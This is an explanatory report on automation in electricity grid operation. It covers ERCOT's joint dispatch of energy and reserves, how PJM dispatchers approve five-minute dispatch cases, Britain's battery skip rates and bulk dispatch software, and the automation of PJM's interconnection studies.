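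Suppose a tank has to stay between 60 and 70°C, and keeping it at 65°C takes 1 MWh of electricity an hour. Power costs $20 per MWh this hour and $80 the next. With an ordinary controller set to 65°C, the electricity costs $100 over the two hours. An economic controller could use 1.5 MWh this hour, letting the tank warm up, and only 0.5 MWh the next. If the extra heat losses are small, the tank ends at about 65°C and the electricity costs $70.

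The engineers have to give the controller a value for the heat left in the tank at the end of the plan. Otherwise, letting the tank cool always looks like a saving. They also need a margin at 70°C, for the same reason as on a full power line.

Stability is harder to prove for an economic predictive controller than for an ordinary one. The standard proof relies on the ordinary controller always doing worse when it moves away from its target. An economic controller may save money by moving away for a while, and the cheapest plan may never settle at a fixed point. It also needs a model of how the plant changes over time, while feedback optimization typically requires only a model of each action's eventual effect, as Dall'Anese and colleagues point out.

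### Texas puts energy and reserves in one calculation

Market software now also merges layers in routine grid operation. On December 5, 2025, ERCOT (2025), which runs most of the Texas grid, announced that it had begun choosing energy and reserves together in its real-time market.

ERCOT used to assign reserves a day ahead, and its five-minute dispatch could use only the remaining capacity for energy. If a company could no longer provide its reserves, ERCOT ran a supplementary market to reassign them. Under the new program, described in *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026), ERCOT decides every five minutes whether each available megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve. The program also treats a battery as one unit that can charge or discharge, whereas the old software treated it as a generator and a separate load.

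Suppose the grid needs 100 MW of energy and 100 MW of reserve. One company has a gas plant that can generate 100 MW at $40 per MWh, and another has a battery that offers the same amount at $60. If the day-ahead market assigned the reserve to the gas plant, the battery must supply the energy, which costs $6,000 an hour. The joint calculation can swap their roles and reduce the cost to $4,000 an hour.

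The calculation also sets a price for reserve that reflects the profit plants forgo by holding back capacity. When energy sells for $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant that could generate at $40 forgoes $20 in profit on every megawatt-hour it holds back, so the reserve price has to be at least $20.

This merger combines the real-time assignment of reserves with dispatch. AGC remains separate, although the five-minute program decides which units hold capacity for it.

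ERCOT (2026) projected savings of more than $1 billion a year and expected operators to take fewer manual actions. The early operating results, which Collins (2026), in *Commercial Markets Update*, gave to ERCOT's board, are more limited:

- The real-time program often moved reserves to different units from those chosen a day ahead, especially the reserves that AGC uses.
- It resolved some reserve shortages that had appeared in the day-ahead market.
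- Transmission limits affected dispatch less often in December and January than in November.
- In February, ERCOT did not order any plants to run outside the market for reliability. This had not happened in more than two years.

The reassigned reserves are a direct effect of the new program, but the other improvements could have additional causes. Comparing winter months with November mixes the program's effect with the season's, and Collins noted that mild weather had lowered demand in February.

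Prices also fell. In *6 Months in Review*, an analysis for the data company Yes Energy, Sheldon (2026) compared prices from December to June with those from the same months a year earlier. The average real-time price fell by 11.6%, from $30.20 to $26.69 per MWh, and the day-ahead price fell by 15.5%. But Sheldon left out a severe winter storm in January 2026, which removed some costly days from the later period only.

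Texas also had much more spare capacity than before. In *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, McDonald (2026), who directs the independent monitor of the Texas market, reported that the reserves available at any moment averaged more than 11,000 MW in 2025, compared with about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022. Most of the increase came from new solar plants and batteries. McDonald found that shortages had almost stopped affecting prices even before the merger, so the price data don't show how much money the joint calculation saved.

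### From simulation to routine operation

The evidence is strongest for mergers in the slower layers. Dall'Anese and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with feedback optimization and a deployment in which it managed reactive power on a local distribution network. Both relied on the assumption that the grid's frequency controls had already settled, so neither tested a merger with AGC.

| What is merged | Best evidence so far |
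|---|---|
| Primary control and dispatch in a microgrid | Mathematical proof and simulation |
| AGC and dispatch | Simulation of one hour on a test network |
| Primary and secondary control, using a disturbance estimate | Simulation on a test network |
| Optimization and live control of a local network, without frequency control | Laboratory experiment and field deployment |
| Dispatch and real-time assignment of reserves | Routine operation in Texas since December 2025 |

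### What people still choose

A merged controller minimizes only what its designers include in its objective, so it won't account for battery wear or pollution if they leave those out. People also decide how much power a line may carry, how big a safety margin to keep, and how quickly the controller should react. They set the reaction speed with numbers called gains. High gains help the controller keep up with changes in demand but can make the grid unstable.

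In a layered system, a dispatcher can change one schedule without changing the rule that produced it. The merged controller in the New England simulation doesn't produce a separate schedule every 15 minutes, so people who want a different result have to change the controller's costs, limits, margins or gains. Those changes also apply to every later adjustment.

One of these choices went wrong in Texas. ERCOT uses a demand curve for each type of reserve, which sets how much the program should pay for each additional megawatt. Non-spinning reserve is a slower type that includes plants not yet running. McDonald's *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report* (February 2026) found that the program was buying more than the planned amount of this reserve but still setting a shortage price for it. It often cost more than the other types. McDonald recommended ending the curve at the planned amount and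 then redesigning it. Collins, by contrast, said the program could buy extra non-spinning reserve when it made economic sense. In July, Sheldon reported that market participants were still discussing solutions.

ERCOT and the companies in its market are also reviewing price caps, how long each reserve must last, and the highest price the program can put on a congested line. ERCOT has already tightened the setting for how close to the best possible solution the software must get before it stops.

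People also decided to merge the calculations, and the process took years. Texas's utility regulator asked for studies in 2017, and ERCOT and the market monitor published theirs in June 2018, according to ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2024). The new program started more than seven years later. ERCOT's *Real Time Co-optimization Update* (2025) reported that staff had found five violations of the market's rules in the early days of operation and planned emergency fixes over the next two weeks.

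The biggest remaining disagreement is about how much reserve Texas needs. ERCOT has raised its targets considerably since 2020, arguing that wind and solar output can change unexpectedly and that batteries may run out of energy. McDonald considers the targets inflated and argues that shortages would have become more common, not rarer, if these risks were substantial. The joint calculation can find a cheaper way to meet a target, but people still have to decide how much protection against blackouts is worth buying.

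## Does a person still approve each five-minute dispatch?

Unlike a merged controller, ordinary five-minute dispatch still produces a schedule that a dispatcher can check. PJM, the largest US grid operator, sends the schedule to power plants only after approval, and documents from 2026 indicate that a dispatcher still gives that approval. Dispatchers also adjust the calculation's inputs, and those adjustments may matter more than the approval.

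### Three buttons

PJM's dispatch program uses a forecast of demand about ten minutes ahead. The forecast can be wrong, and some plants won't follow the program's instructions exactly. Dispatchers allow for this with a load bias, which is the number of megawatts they add to or subtract from the forecast. Baizman (2019), of PJM's real-time market operations, explained that dispatchers base the bias on actual demand, actual exchanges with neighboring grids and how the plants are performing.

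Each run of the program solves the same dispatch problem for several levels of bias. PJM calls each combination of inputs a case. In 2020, each run had three cases, and PJM's training slides, *SCED Case Input Bias* (2020), describe minus, base and plus buttons, one for each case. Suppose the forecast is 90,000 MW, but plants are generating 300 MW more than their instructions. A dispatcher might set the base case 300 MW below the forecast and the other two cases 500 MW below and above the base case. The program would then solve for demand of 89,200, 89,700 and 90,200 MW. Pressing a button approves that case and sends its instructions to every plant under dispatch.

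PJM advised dispatchers to keep the bias within about 1,000 MW either way in normal conditions. That is roughly 1% of PJM's average demand in 2025. The program spreads the bias over the whole region, so a dispatcher can't use it to correct a forecast for one city.

The dispatcher is supposed to choose the case that will keep ACE within its limits, while watching lines that are close to overloading. According to Baizman, dispatchers check whether the results make sense in light of their experience before approving them. They do this without recalculating the dispatch, by looking for unusually high or low values, data alarms and total generation moving the wrong way. A strange price can also be a warning, because it may come from bad input data.

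If nobody approves a new case, the last approved one stays in force for both instructions and prices. PJM's market manual (2024) lists software failures, bad data and events such as a generator trip as reasons a case might go unapproved. After a trip, the old case can be badly out of date. *Synchronized Reserve Events* (2021), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, describes how dispatchers give plants new instructions by voice while the electronic instructions and prices still reflect the grid before the trip.

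### Two and a half seconds, or two minutes

Baizman reported that a set of three cases took about 70 seconds to solve, 20 seconds to appear on the dispatcher's screen and 2.5 seconds to approve. The 2.5 seconds could be how long the dispatcher spent on the decision, or just as easily how long the system took to process the click. The figure comes from a list of software performance times, with no explanation of whose time it measures.

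*Education* (Shah, 2024), a later PJM presentation, described runs that by then produced five cases, took about 1.5 minutes to solve and left about two minutes for review. Solving and review together therefore take about three and a half of the five minutes before the next run. In two minutes, a dispatcher can compare a few totals and look into an alarm, but can't question the output of each of hundreds of plants. A dispatcher who took much longer would be reviewing a solution that was about to be replaced.

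### What dispatchers chose

Each run of PJM's program produced three cases, and a dispatcher would normally approve no more than one of them. From January to May 2019, according to the monitor's counts in Josyula, the program solved 242,076 cases and dispatchers approved 62,252. The approval rate was about 26% measured by case, but about 77% measured by run.

The remaining 23% were not necessarily rejections, because the program ran every three minutes and so produced more runs than there were five-minute intervals to fill. Dispatchers could also start a run themselves, which probably explains why there were about 534 runs a day instead of the 480 expected from a three-minute schedule.

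By May 2020, PJM had slowed the automatic runs to one every four minutes, and approvals had fallen from about 412 a day to about 304. PJM also published which of the three cases dispatchers chose that month. It identified the cases by number, but their average biases suggest which button each number stands for.

| Case approved, May 2020 | Number | Share | Average bias | Range of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
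| Base | 4,831 | 51% | −186 MW | −2,500 to +1,500 MW |
| Minus | 2,439 | 26% | −691 MW | −2,600 to +1,200 MW |
| Plus | 2,146 | 23% | +325 MW | −1,500 to +2,000 MW |

Dispatchers chose something other than the base case almost half the time, so they were not simply choosing the same case every five minutes. We can't tell from the table whether their choices were better than the base case would have been.

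In the first five months of 2019, the program's inputs usually departed from the forecast. The bias was negative in 73% of the cases PJM ran, by an average of 843 MW. It was positive in 15%, by an average of 456 MW, and zero in 12%. Since the three cases in a run had different biases, at most about 37% of runs can have included a case with the unadjusted forecast. PJM's 2020 slides list both automatic and manual sources for the bias, so software may have set some of these values.

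Corrections that go the same way three-quarters of the time suggest a consistent error in the inputs or consistent caution by dispatchers. A better forecasting program could probably learn much of this pattern, but the less predictable corrections would be harder to automate.

PJM also has a program that looks two hours ahead and recommends which quick-starting gas turbines to turn on. In May 2020, the average bias in the cases dispatchers approved in that program was +207 MW, compared with −200 MW in the five-minute program. A plausible reason is that dispatchers wanted to be sure of having enough plants running, then found they needed less output. Too high a bias costs more in the two-hour program because a turbine that starts unnecessarily has to run for two hours by default.

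### The plan to approve cases automatically

After an event on July 10, 2018, when PJM's ACE was low, questions arose about who approves cases and by what criteria. In 2019, PJM's members received a problem statement with a request to review both. In a July 2020 filing to FERC, PJM (2020) confirmed that dispatchers approved every case manually and announced a long-term plan under which the software would approve any solution that a dispatcher did not approve within five minutes.

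The plan would have kept the button, but plants would have received new instructions even if nobody pressed it. Under manual approval, they keep following the old instructions when nobody presses it. That is safer when the new case contains bad data, but probably worse after a plant has tripped, because the old case still includes the lost output.

Rebecca Carroll, PJM's director of dispatch, argued for caution in an affidavit attached to the filing. PJM has to recover from the loss of its largest unit within 15 minutes, which is three dispatch intervals. PJM also serves about a third of the demand on the eastern grid, so a fault elsewhere can also require new instructions immediately. Dispatchers therefore had to be able to run and approve a case whenever they needed one. Carroll also wanted PJM to train them in a simulator before any change and, if possible, to run the new software alongside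 the old.

The affidavit describes a 2016 failure at another grid operator. Its market software sent invalid instructions to power plants, and the dispatchers could not override them. ACE reached −3,227 MW, and frequency fell to 59.83 Hz. Carroll concluded that more automation increases the risk that dispatchers lose track of what is happening, and that software should let them step in when something goes wrong.

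The second lesson is well supported, but it requires only that dispatchers can override a solution, not that they approve every case. PJM's plan would have met it, provided that dispatchers could still stop or replace an automatic solution. The first lesson is a stronger objection to the plan, because dispatchers have less reason to look at the screen if they can let a timer run than if they have to press a button every five minutes. A single failure doesn't show how large that effect is.

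The market monitor wanted PJM to end its overlapping instructions. According to FERC, the monitor thought PJM could do this without automating approval, which could come later. But since 2018, the monitor has asked PJM to define clear criteria for approving cases, to minimize dispatchers' discretion.

### Approval in 2025 and 2026

PJM's new five-minute system went live on November 1, 2021. It included another of the long-term changes from the 2020 filing, a new way of estimating each plant's output at the time its next instruction takes effect. Under PJM's 2024 manual, dispatchers still enter the bias values and plants still follow a solution once it is approved, but the manual does not mention a timer.

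Evidence from 2026 also points to human approval. In March, Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) repeated the request for criteria for "operator approval" and listed it as only partly adopted. The rules now cover when to approve a case that shows a shortage of reserves, but not which of several cases to choose or how much bias to use. The March edition of PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) lists 34 shortage cases that PJM approved, with reasons, and the July edition lists eight. Dispatchers very likely still choose among cases, though these documents don't rule out a timer that takes over if nobody chooses.

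### When the choice changes the price

The choice of case affects prices, which can rise steeply when the approved case shows reserves below the requirement. In 5,496 five-minute intervals in 2025, or 5.2% of the year, at least one solution showed a shortage. PJM charged shortage prices in only 147 of them.

The gap doesn't mean that dispatchers hid thousands of real shortages, because a case with a high bias assumes more demand and may show a shortage when the others don't. In 3,672 of those intervals, about two-thirds, only one solution showed a shortage, and the dispatcher may have had good reason to think that its demand figure was too high. In the other 1,824, more than one did, which is harder to explain by a single pessimistic assumption. Without a rule for choosing among solutions, an outsider can't easily tell a sound judgment from one that happened to keep prices down. Scarcity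 added $1.00 to PJM's average price of $50.73 per megawatt-hour in 2025, so approving even a few more solutions with shortages would have cost customers a noticeable amount.

The limits on power lines had a bigger effect. PJM can build a safety margin into a line's limit, and if the program can't keep the flow below the reduced limit, it adds a penalty to the price. These penalties accounted for $5.65 of the average price in 2025, up from $3.01 in 2024. Monitoring Analytics attributed the increase mainly to PJM's decisions to lower the limits, and has asked PJM to end discretionary reductions, both manual and automatic. A dispatcher who approves a case accepts the limits already in it, which means much of the human judgment comes before approval.

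### Intervening without approving each run

In Texas, as in Australia's national market, dispatch solutions take effect without a person approving each one. ERCOT's training course *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025) shows the five-minute awards from SCED feeding into load frequency control, ERCOT's name for AGC.

People step in when the grid departs from the plan. Under the procedures of ERCOT (2026), an operator may start an extra SCED run in conditions such as these:

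- Frequency has been more than 0.05 Hz from normal for over five minutes.
- A generator has tripped, but frequency is still above 59.91 Hz.
- AGC has used about half of its reserve.
- About a minute has passed since certain fast reserves came into use.

The operator may also start a run whenever frequency needs help to recover, and must log every action. A Texas operator decides when the regular cycle is too slow, while a PJM dispatcher also decides whether to send out each regular solution. If neither acts, the Texas plants still get new instructions, but the PJM plants keep the old ones unless PJM has introduced its timer.

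Some interventions make up for information the program lacks. Shah gives the example of a solar farm that has told PJM it can produce 100 MW but is producing only 50, perhaps because the owner has not updated the figure. A line is overloaded, and more output from the farm would relieve it. The program instructs the farm to go up to 100 MW, and its solution shows the overload as relieved. The extra 50 MW never arrives, the line stays overloaded, and a dispatcher has to instruct another plant manually. Accurate data from the farm would have helped, but approving the solution or choosing a different bias would not have.

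Better software can also remove the need to intervene. In the early 2000s, Ontario's dispatch program began to optimize over several intervals, up to an hour ahead. It could then start raising the output of slow plants before demand rose, which operators would otherwise have had to do themselves. Yu, Cohen and Danai (2005), in *Multi-interval optimization for real-time power system scheduling in the Ontario electricity market*, reported that the change reduced manual intervention in its first five months and improved the scheduling of plants. The period is short and the report came from ABB, which sells grid-control software, but the mechanism is convincing. Ontario was already dispatching every five minutes, so operators had less to do because the program looked further ahead, not because it ran faster.

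### What 288 approvals a day amount to

There are 288 five-minute dispatches a day, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 9.6 hours. A dispatcher on a 12-hour shift would make 144 of these decisions while also dealing with overloaded lines and telephone calls.

A dispatcher can't deliberate over 144 complete schedules in a shift, but can notice obvious errors and make frequent small corrections to the forecast by choosing the level of demand that seems most likely. The value of the approval as a check depends on how often dispatchers stop a bad case that automatic tests would have let through, and PJM's approval counts don't measure that.

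The two minutes also limit how much faster dispatch could become while a person approves each solution. Faster computers could cut the 1.5 minutes the program needs to solve the cases, but not the time a person needs to read the results. If PJM moved to one-minute dispatch, each review would have to take less than a minute, or dispatchers would have to approve several solutions at once. More likely, PJM would send the solutions out automatically, as Texas does, and dispatchers would set the bias and the line limits and step in when something went wrong.

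## What happened in Britain when dispatchers could not keep up with batteries?

When a PJM dispatcher approves a case, every plant gets its instructions at once. Until December 2023, engineers in Britain's control room had to instruct units one at a time, and could send only two or three instructions a minute. As companies connected more batteries, most of them much smaller than a power station, engineers often skipped cheap ones because they didn't have time to instruct them all. New software then removed much of this limit within weeks, which makes Britain close to a natural experiment on what happens when human speed limits dispatch.

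### How Britain's balancing market works

British companies mostly schedule their own power plants. They tell the grid operator, NESO, how much each unit will generate or use in every half-hour, and these plans become final an hour before the half-hour starts. The plans rarely add up to exactly what customers need, and some of the planned flows would overload power lines. Engineers correct both problems by buying changes in output through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Each unit can submit up to five pairs of prices for each half-hour, according to National Grid ESO's *Enhancing Energy Storage in the Balancing Mechanism* (2023). Each pair consists of an offer, which is the price for generating more or using less, and a bid, which is the price for generating less or using more.

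The national balancing engineer controls frequency and sets a megawatt target for each zone, or group of units. The national engineer dispatches the batteries and hydro plants, because they respond fastest, and zonal engineers choose units to meet the other targets. Every five minutes, a program calculates the cheapest national combination of units. If conditions change between runs, engineers must work out the adjustments themselves.

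The zones can raise costs even when everyone follows price order. Suppose the cheapest extra power is in the north, at £90 per MWh, but the national engineer raises the target for the south. The southern engineer then picks the cheapest unit there, at £100. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* explains that the zones exist partly to manage workload and do not match the limits of the network.

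### Why large plants were easier to use

Suppose the grid suddenly needs another 600 MW. An engineer can get it from two 300 MW units with two instructions, which takes a minute at most. Getting it from 50 MW batteries takes 12 instructions, or four to six minutes, and by then the grid may need a different amount.

Engineers faced this choice after the French link failed on December 22, 2023. Modo Energy, a company that analyzes battery markets, found that the engineers passed over 33 batteries and called on Dinorwig, a pumped-storage hydro plant in Wales. Four instructions to Dinorwig provided as much power as 33 instructions to batteries would have. Six minutes of energy from Dinorwig cost £7,500, about £2,100 (38%) more than the batteries would have cost. But one engineer would have needed at least 11 minutes to instruct all the batteries, so Dinorwig was probably the right choice with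 the tools available that day.

### Counting skips

A skip occurs when the control room passes over an available unit and uses a more expensive one. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) explains the calculation, which covers five minutes at a time and treats bids and offers separately. Suppose engineers need 5 MWh, and eleven units each offer 1 MWh at prices of £10, £20 and so on up to £110. The engineers accept the units at £10, £20, £50, £60 and £90. The five cheapest units were those priced from £10 to £50, so the engineers skipped the two at £30 and £40. The skip rate is two out of five, or 40%, and the skips cost £80.

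Before making this comparison, NESO removes units that engineers could not have used in time, such as plants that need more than half an hour's notice, and actions that engineers took to protect the network. In the figures NESO presented in January 2026, these exclusions left about 5 of the 22.6 terawatt-hours of accepted bids and offers, so the headline skip rate covers less than a quarter of that volume.

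LCP Delta (2024), a consultancy that NESO hired to study skips, had earlier used half-hour periods and compared each unit with the most expensive one accepted. In the example, that method would also count the unused offers at £70 and £80 as skipped. Four of the nine offers up to £90 went unused, so the rate would be 44%. With this method, one very expensive action can make many cheaper units look skipped. If the last unit accepted had cost £110 instead of £90, the rate would have risen to 55%, while the newer method would still give 40%.

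### The early estimates

Battery companies began publicizing the problem in 2023. The Electricity Storage Network, a trade group, complained to the operator in an open letter that the average skip rate for large batteries was 80%. Later estimates for that year were higher.

| Period | Battery skip rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to May 2023 | 80% | Electricity Storage Network, as cited by LCP Delta |
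| Published July 2023 | 91% | Modo Energy's *Quick Take* (2023) |
| 2023 | 93% (offers) | LCP Delta |
| January to July 2024 | 83% (offers) | LCP Delta |
| January to June 2025 | 49% | ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* |
| January to June 2026 | 38% | ESS News |

These figures do not form one series, because the methods differ in the periods they use, the actions they exclude and whether they cover bids as well as offers. NESO, the operator, cannot apply its present method to dates before December 2024 because it did not keep some of the data, according to *Skip rates*, its main page on the subject. The drop from 83% to 49% could therefore come partly from the change of method, and the last two rows are a much better comparison.

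NESO has had to correct even recent figures. In November 2025, its *Dispatch Transparency Project updates* (2025) reported that a software bug had wrongly included some slow plants in the calculation. Fixing the bug lowered the skip rate for bids in January 2025 from 53% to 49%.

Estimates of the cost vary too. The Electricity Storage Network said outdated computer systems and manual work had cost consumers £150 million, according to Energy Jobline's *Outdated ESO systems favour high carbon assets, costing consumers £150m*. Modo Energy (2024) calculated that battery skips had raised the market's total costs by 1.5% over the period it studied. For 2025, NESO put the cost of skips across all technologies at £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million a year. That was 3.5% of its spending on balancing energy in the market.

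NESO considers its own figure too high. The calculation treats each five-minute period separately, so it can count a battery as available even after the battery would have run out of energy. Limiting each battery to one full charge and discharge a day would cut the estimate by about a quarter.

### What bulk dispatch does

On December 12, 2023, the control room began using the Open Balancing Platform, new software that can instruct many units at once. The platform first covered the battery zone and a zone of other small units.

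An engineer tells the platform how many megawatts a zone must provide. The platform then uses an optimization to choose units that can meet the target at low cost and, according to NESO, creates and sends their instructions automatically. It can send 300 instructions at once. The engineer still decides how much power the zone should provide and when to ask for it, but no longer has to choose each battery or write its instruction.

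### The platform's expensive instructions

On the platform's first day, two international links failed, and engineers used it to dispatch both zones. But National Grid ESO reported that month that, within days, the platform had issued four very expensive battery instructions without properly warning the engineers. One was large enough to count as a Manifest Error, a mistake that allows a committee to replace the price under market rules.

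The fault could occur when the platform changed a battery's output quickly just before or after the boundary between two half-hours. Months of testing had not revealed it. According to Modo Energy, engineers went back to the old system for batteries on December 15, so bulk dispatch was unavailable when they chose Dinorwig a week later. They kept using the platform for other small units.

The platform resumed dispatching batteries on January 8, 2024, after a repair. National Grid ESO's *Enhancing Storage in the Balancing Mechanism (BM)* (2024) describes two more problems in the following weeks:

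- When an owner changed a battery's declared limits during an instruction, the platform sometimes bought a small amount of energy at a high price. The cost was so low that the operator kept the platform running until it released a fix on February 6.
- On January 31 and February 4, engineers asked for power that only expensive units could supply. The optimizer did what they had asked, but its warnings about the cost were inadequate. The operator improved them on February 6.

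Elexon runs the market's payment system. Its *Manifest Error Claim ME045 and ME046* (2024) records that a disputes committee upheld two claims about February 4 and agreed to replace the prices.

The high-cost instructions in the second case did not come from a fault in the optimizer. An engineer who writes instructions individually can notice each unit's price and reconsider how much power to buy. With bulk dispatch, the engineer chooses the total first and depends on the software's warnings to learn that the last few megawatts are very expensive.

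### What changed after the relaunch

The best evidence that human speed had limited the use of batteries comes from the weeks around the January relaunch. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* reported a 47% rise in the energy dispatched from batteries. In the eight weeks before the relaunch, the control room had made more use of larger batteries, even after allowing for their size. Afterward, size no longer predicted how much the control room used a battery, and price mattered more. We would expect this change if engineers had been favoring large batteries to save time. But the operator also began including batteries in its advance planning on January 27 and added an engineer in February, so the software may not explain the whole increase.

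Engineers still had to send instructions by hand when they used batteries to manage the network. Modo Energy's *Skip rates* (2024) found that the skip rate for these actions fell only from 97% to 91% between December 2023 and August 2024, while the overall battery skip rate fell from 90% to 76%. Manual dispatch is a plausible reason for the difference, although network actions are also harder to choose by price because location matters.

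Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347% and the energy they covered by 425%, according to NESO, so the energy in an average instruction fell by nearly two-thirds. The control room could now make many small changes that would once have taken too long to arrange.

In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, counted more than 200,000 balancing actions of all kinds in June 2026. That averages between four and five a minute, day and night. One engineer working by hand at the old rate, without a break, could have sent at most about 130,000 in the month.

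The skip rate for all technologies fell more slowly, from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) set an average target of 30% for the first half of 2026, and the monthly figures from January to May were between 29% and 31%. NESO credits the platform and a monitoring tool that shows engineers which units to choose next to avoid a skip.

Most of the improvement in the battery skip rate, from 49% to 38%, seems to have come before 2026. NESO's *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (2026) reported that the rate had stayed roughly constant during the year. The control room was using more battery energy, but batteries were also offering more at competitive prices. In September, Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) disputed that the rate was still improving. NESO had planned to add new battery data to its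 calculation on June 25, so figures for the second half of 2026 may not be comparable either.

### Skips that faster dispatch cannot prevent

Missing data kept batteries out of use even when engineers had time to instruct them. The control room knew how much power a battery could deliver, but not for how long, so it capped each instruction at 15 minutes and waited for the owner to update the battery's limits before sending another. A single instruction could therefore draw only 12.5 MWh from a 50 MW battery holding 100 MWh. The operator raised the cap to 30 minutes in March 2024.

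This also affected decisions made hours earlier. If planners can't count on batteries for the evening, they may start a gas plant. Once started, the plant may have to run for hours at a minimum output, which reduces the need for batteries. Faster instructions in the evening can't undo that choice. New rules required owners to start reporting, by November 5, 2026, how much energy their batteries can deliver or absorb, so that engineers no longer have to guess.

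Network limits cause other skips. When a line out of Scotland is full, the cheapest battery north of it can't help customers in England. The headline rate leaves out such cases, but they matter to battery owners. Energy-Storage.news' *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints* describes a letter in which developers said the control room skipped some sites 90% of the time when the network was constrained.

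Engineers sometimes have a good reason to skip a cheap battery behind a full line. Suppose the battery plans to sell 25 MWh, which would overload the line. NESO pays it not to discharge. The battery still has the energy, so its owner plans to sell it in the next half-hour, and NESO has to pay again. If the line stays full for five hours, NESO could pay ten times to hold back the same 25 MWh, even though each payment may look like the cheapest choice at the time.

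NESO estimates that this cycle cost between £58 million and £98 million in 2025, well above its estimate for ordinary skips. It considers the owners' behavior rational and blames the incentives. One proposal is that when a line out of an area is full, the output of other generators would be reduced before that of batteries. NESO consulted the industry on its options until November 26, 2026.

Some skips also result from how skips are measured. A slow plant may have to start increasing its output before the half-hour in which it is cheapest. Starting early can lower the total cost, but the first few minutes count as an expensive choice. NESO estimates that the skip rate can't fall below about 21%, though it calls the supporting analysis simplified.

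NESO and its consultants tested 25 possible causes and published the results in *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*. They rated an effect as strong if it changed the skip rate by more than two percentage points or accounted for more than 5% of the energy involved, although some ratings required judgment.

| Possible cause | Rated effect |
|---|---|
| Dividing units into zones | Strong |
| Holding units for frequency response or reserve | Strong |
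| Advice from the older dispatch program | Moderate |
| Characteristics of the Open Balancing Platform | Moderate |
| Failed communication links with units | Moderate |
| Decisions of individual engineers | Weak |

Human speed may still have mattered, even though the result for individual engineers was weak. The analysis mostly tests whether some engineers skip cheap units more than others, and they will all skip them if they all use the same slow tools. It also came two years after bulk dispatch had removed the worst delays. In January 2026, NESO still planned to test whether manual dispatch of many small units caused skips, but the published results do not report this effect separately.

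### More people in the control room

Automating the instructions did not reduce the number of engineers handling batteries. In February 2024, the operator added a balancing engineer for an initial three weeks to support battery dispatch and look for better procedures. It later trained more dispatch engineers, and in 2025 it began keeping a full-time battery dispatch engineer on duty at all hours.

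Adding staff made it harder to tell how much of the later fall in skips came from software. It also suggests that choosing units was only part of the work. Someone still has to decide how much to use the batteries, watch for bad instructions and respond when owners change their limits. Consultants who completed an independent review of the control room in 2025 recommended adding another national balancing engineer.

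### Engineers set limits and software chooses units

NESO's next step is to use optimization for network problems, where manual dispatch has lasted longest. In a report on skip rates, NESO described a feature that lets engineers set limits on power flows by hand and test what would happen if conditions changed. A further feature, constraint optimization, would then select which units to adjust to keep flows within those limits. NESO scheduled it for summer 2025 but moved it to 2026.

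The optimizer has to consider location as well as price. Suppose NESO needs to reduce the flow on a line by 10 MW. Changing one plant's output by 1 MW reduces the flow by 1 MW and costs £60 an hour. Changing another plant's output by 1 MW reduces the flow by only 0.5 MW and costs £40 an hour. Using the first plant would cost £600 an hour, while the second would have to change by 20 MW, at £800 an hour. An engineer choosing by price per megawatt alone would pick the second plant. NESO's planned measure of skips behind full lines is based on the assumption that all plants are equally effective, so it would wrongly count choosing the first plant as a skip.

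A new national optimizer would also coordinate the zones, which could prevent some of the skips that occur when one zone's target rises even though another zone has cheaper power. In January 2026, NESO expected the optimizer to start supplying the main dispatch targets in May, after a trial alongside the existing system.

Under this arrangement, engineers would set the limit on how much power a line may safely carry, and software would decide how to stay within it. But NESO also planned to connect the platform to a network-control system that calculates these limits in real time. Engineers might then set a limit themselves only when they disagreed with the calculated one.

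## Is AI entering the slow layers of grid work?

The new optimizers in Britain and Texas follow rules that engineers wrote. People still do much of the slower work around them, such as deciding which lines can go out of service for repairs, which new plants may connect, and how much to trust a forecast. Grid operators and researchers are developing AI tools for this work, and a few are in use.

Many of the time savings that grid operators report come from ordinary automation, which follows steps that someone specified. AI tools, such as forecasting programs, fast approximations of grid simulations, and language models, instead learn patterns from data. When ordinary software gives a wrong result, an engineer can usually trace it to a rule or an input, but a language model can give a plausible answer that has no basis in the data.

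Forecasting is probably where AI has displaced the least human work, because computers have helped with it for decades. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities use deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, to forecast demand and weather. These forecasts mostly replace ones made by older programs. People correct the forecasts afterward, as PJM's dispatchers do with the load bias, and better forecasts would leave them less to correct.

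### PJM's connection studies

Before a new power plant connects, the grid operator checks whether it would overload any lines and what upgrades it would need. American projects wait five years on average to connect, according to *Tech aims to cut years off grid wait times for energy projects* (Camacho, 2025).

At PJM, engineers build a model of the grid that includes the proposed plants, then simulate power flows and equipment failures. They work out which upgrades would remove any overloads, divide the cost among the projects, and write a report on each. PJM has automated much of this. *PJM Interconnection Queue Progress* (Bielak, 2025) gives times for four of the tasks. The last two columns show the hours saved in the first of two groups of projects and the saving PJM expects in the second.

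| Task | Before automation | After automation | Hours saved, first group | Hours saved, second group (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing upgrade costs | 1–4 hours per report | Seconds | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Writing reports | 2–4 hours per report | 30 minutes per report | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Checking upgrades | 1–2 days per report | 3–6 days for the whole group | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Building the grid model | 2–4 months | 2–4 weeks | 700 | 800 |

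This appears to be ordinary automation, since Bielak listed AI separately as a planned addition. Dividing the cost of an upgrade, for example, doesn't require AI. Suppose a $30 million upgrade is charged to projects in proportion to how much each adds to the overload. If one project adds 20 MW and another adds 10 MW, they pay $20 million and $10 million. The calculation is more complicated with hundreds of projects, but it requires no judgment once the rule and the power flows are settled.

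The software saved a total of 4,700 hours on the first group, a little over two years' work for one person. PJM had scheduled almost two years for that group, so the saving was roughly the work of one full-time employee. The shorter waits are probably more valuable, because engineers can't start simulating until the grid model is ready. Finishing the model in weeks instead of months lets every later step start sooner.

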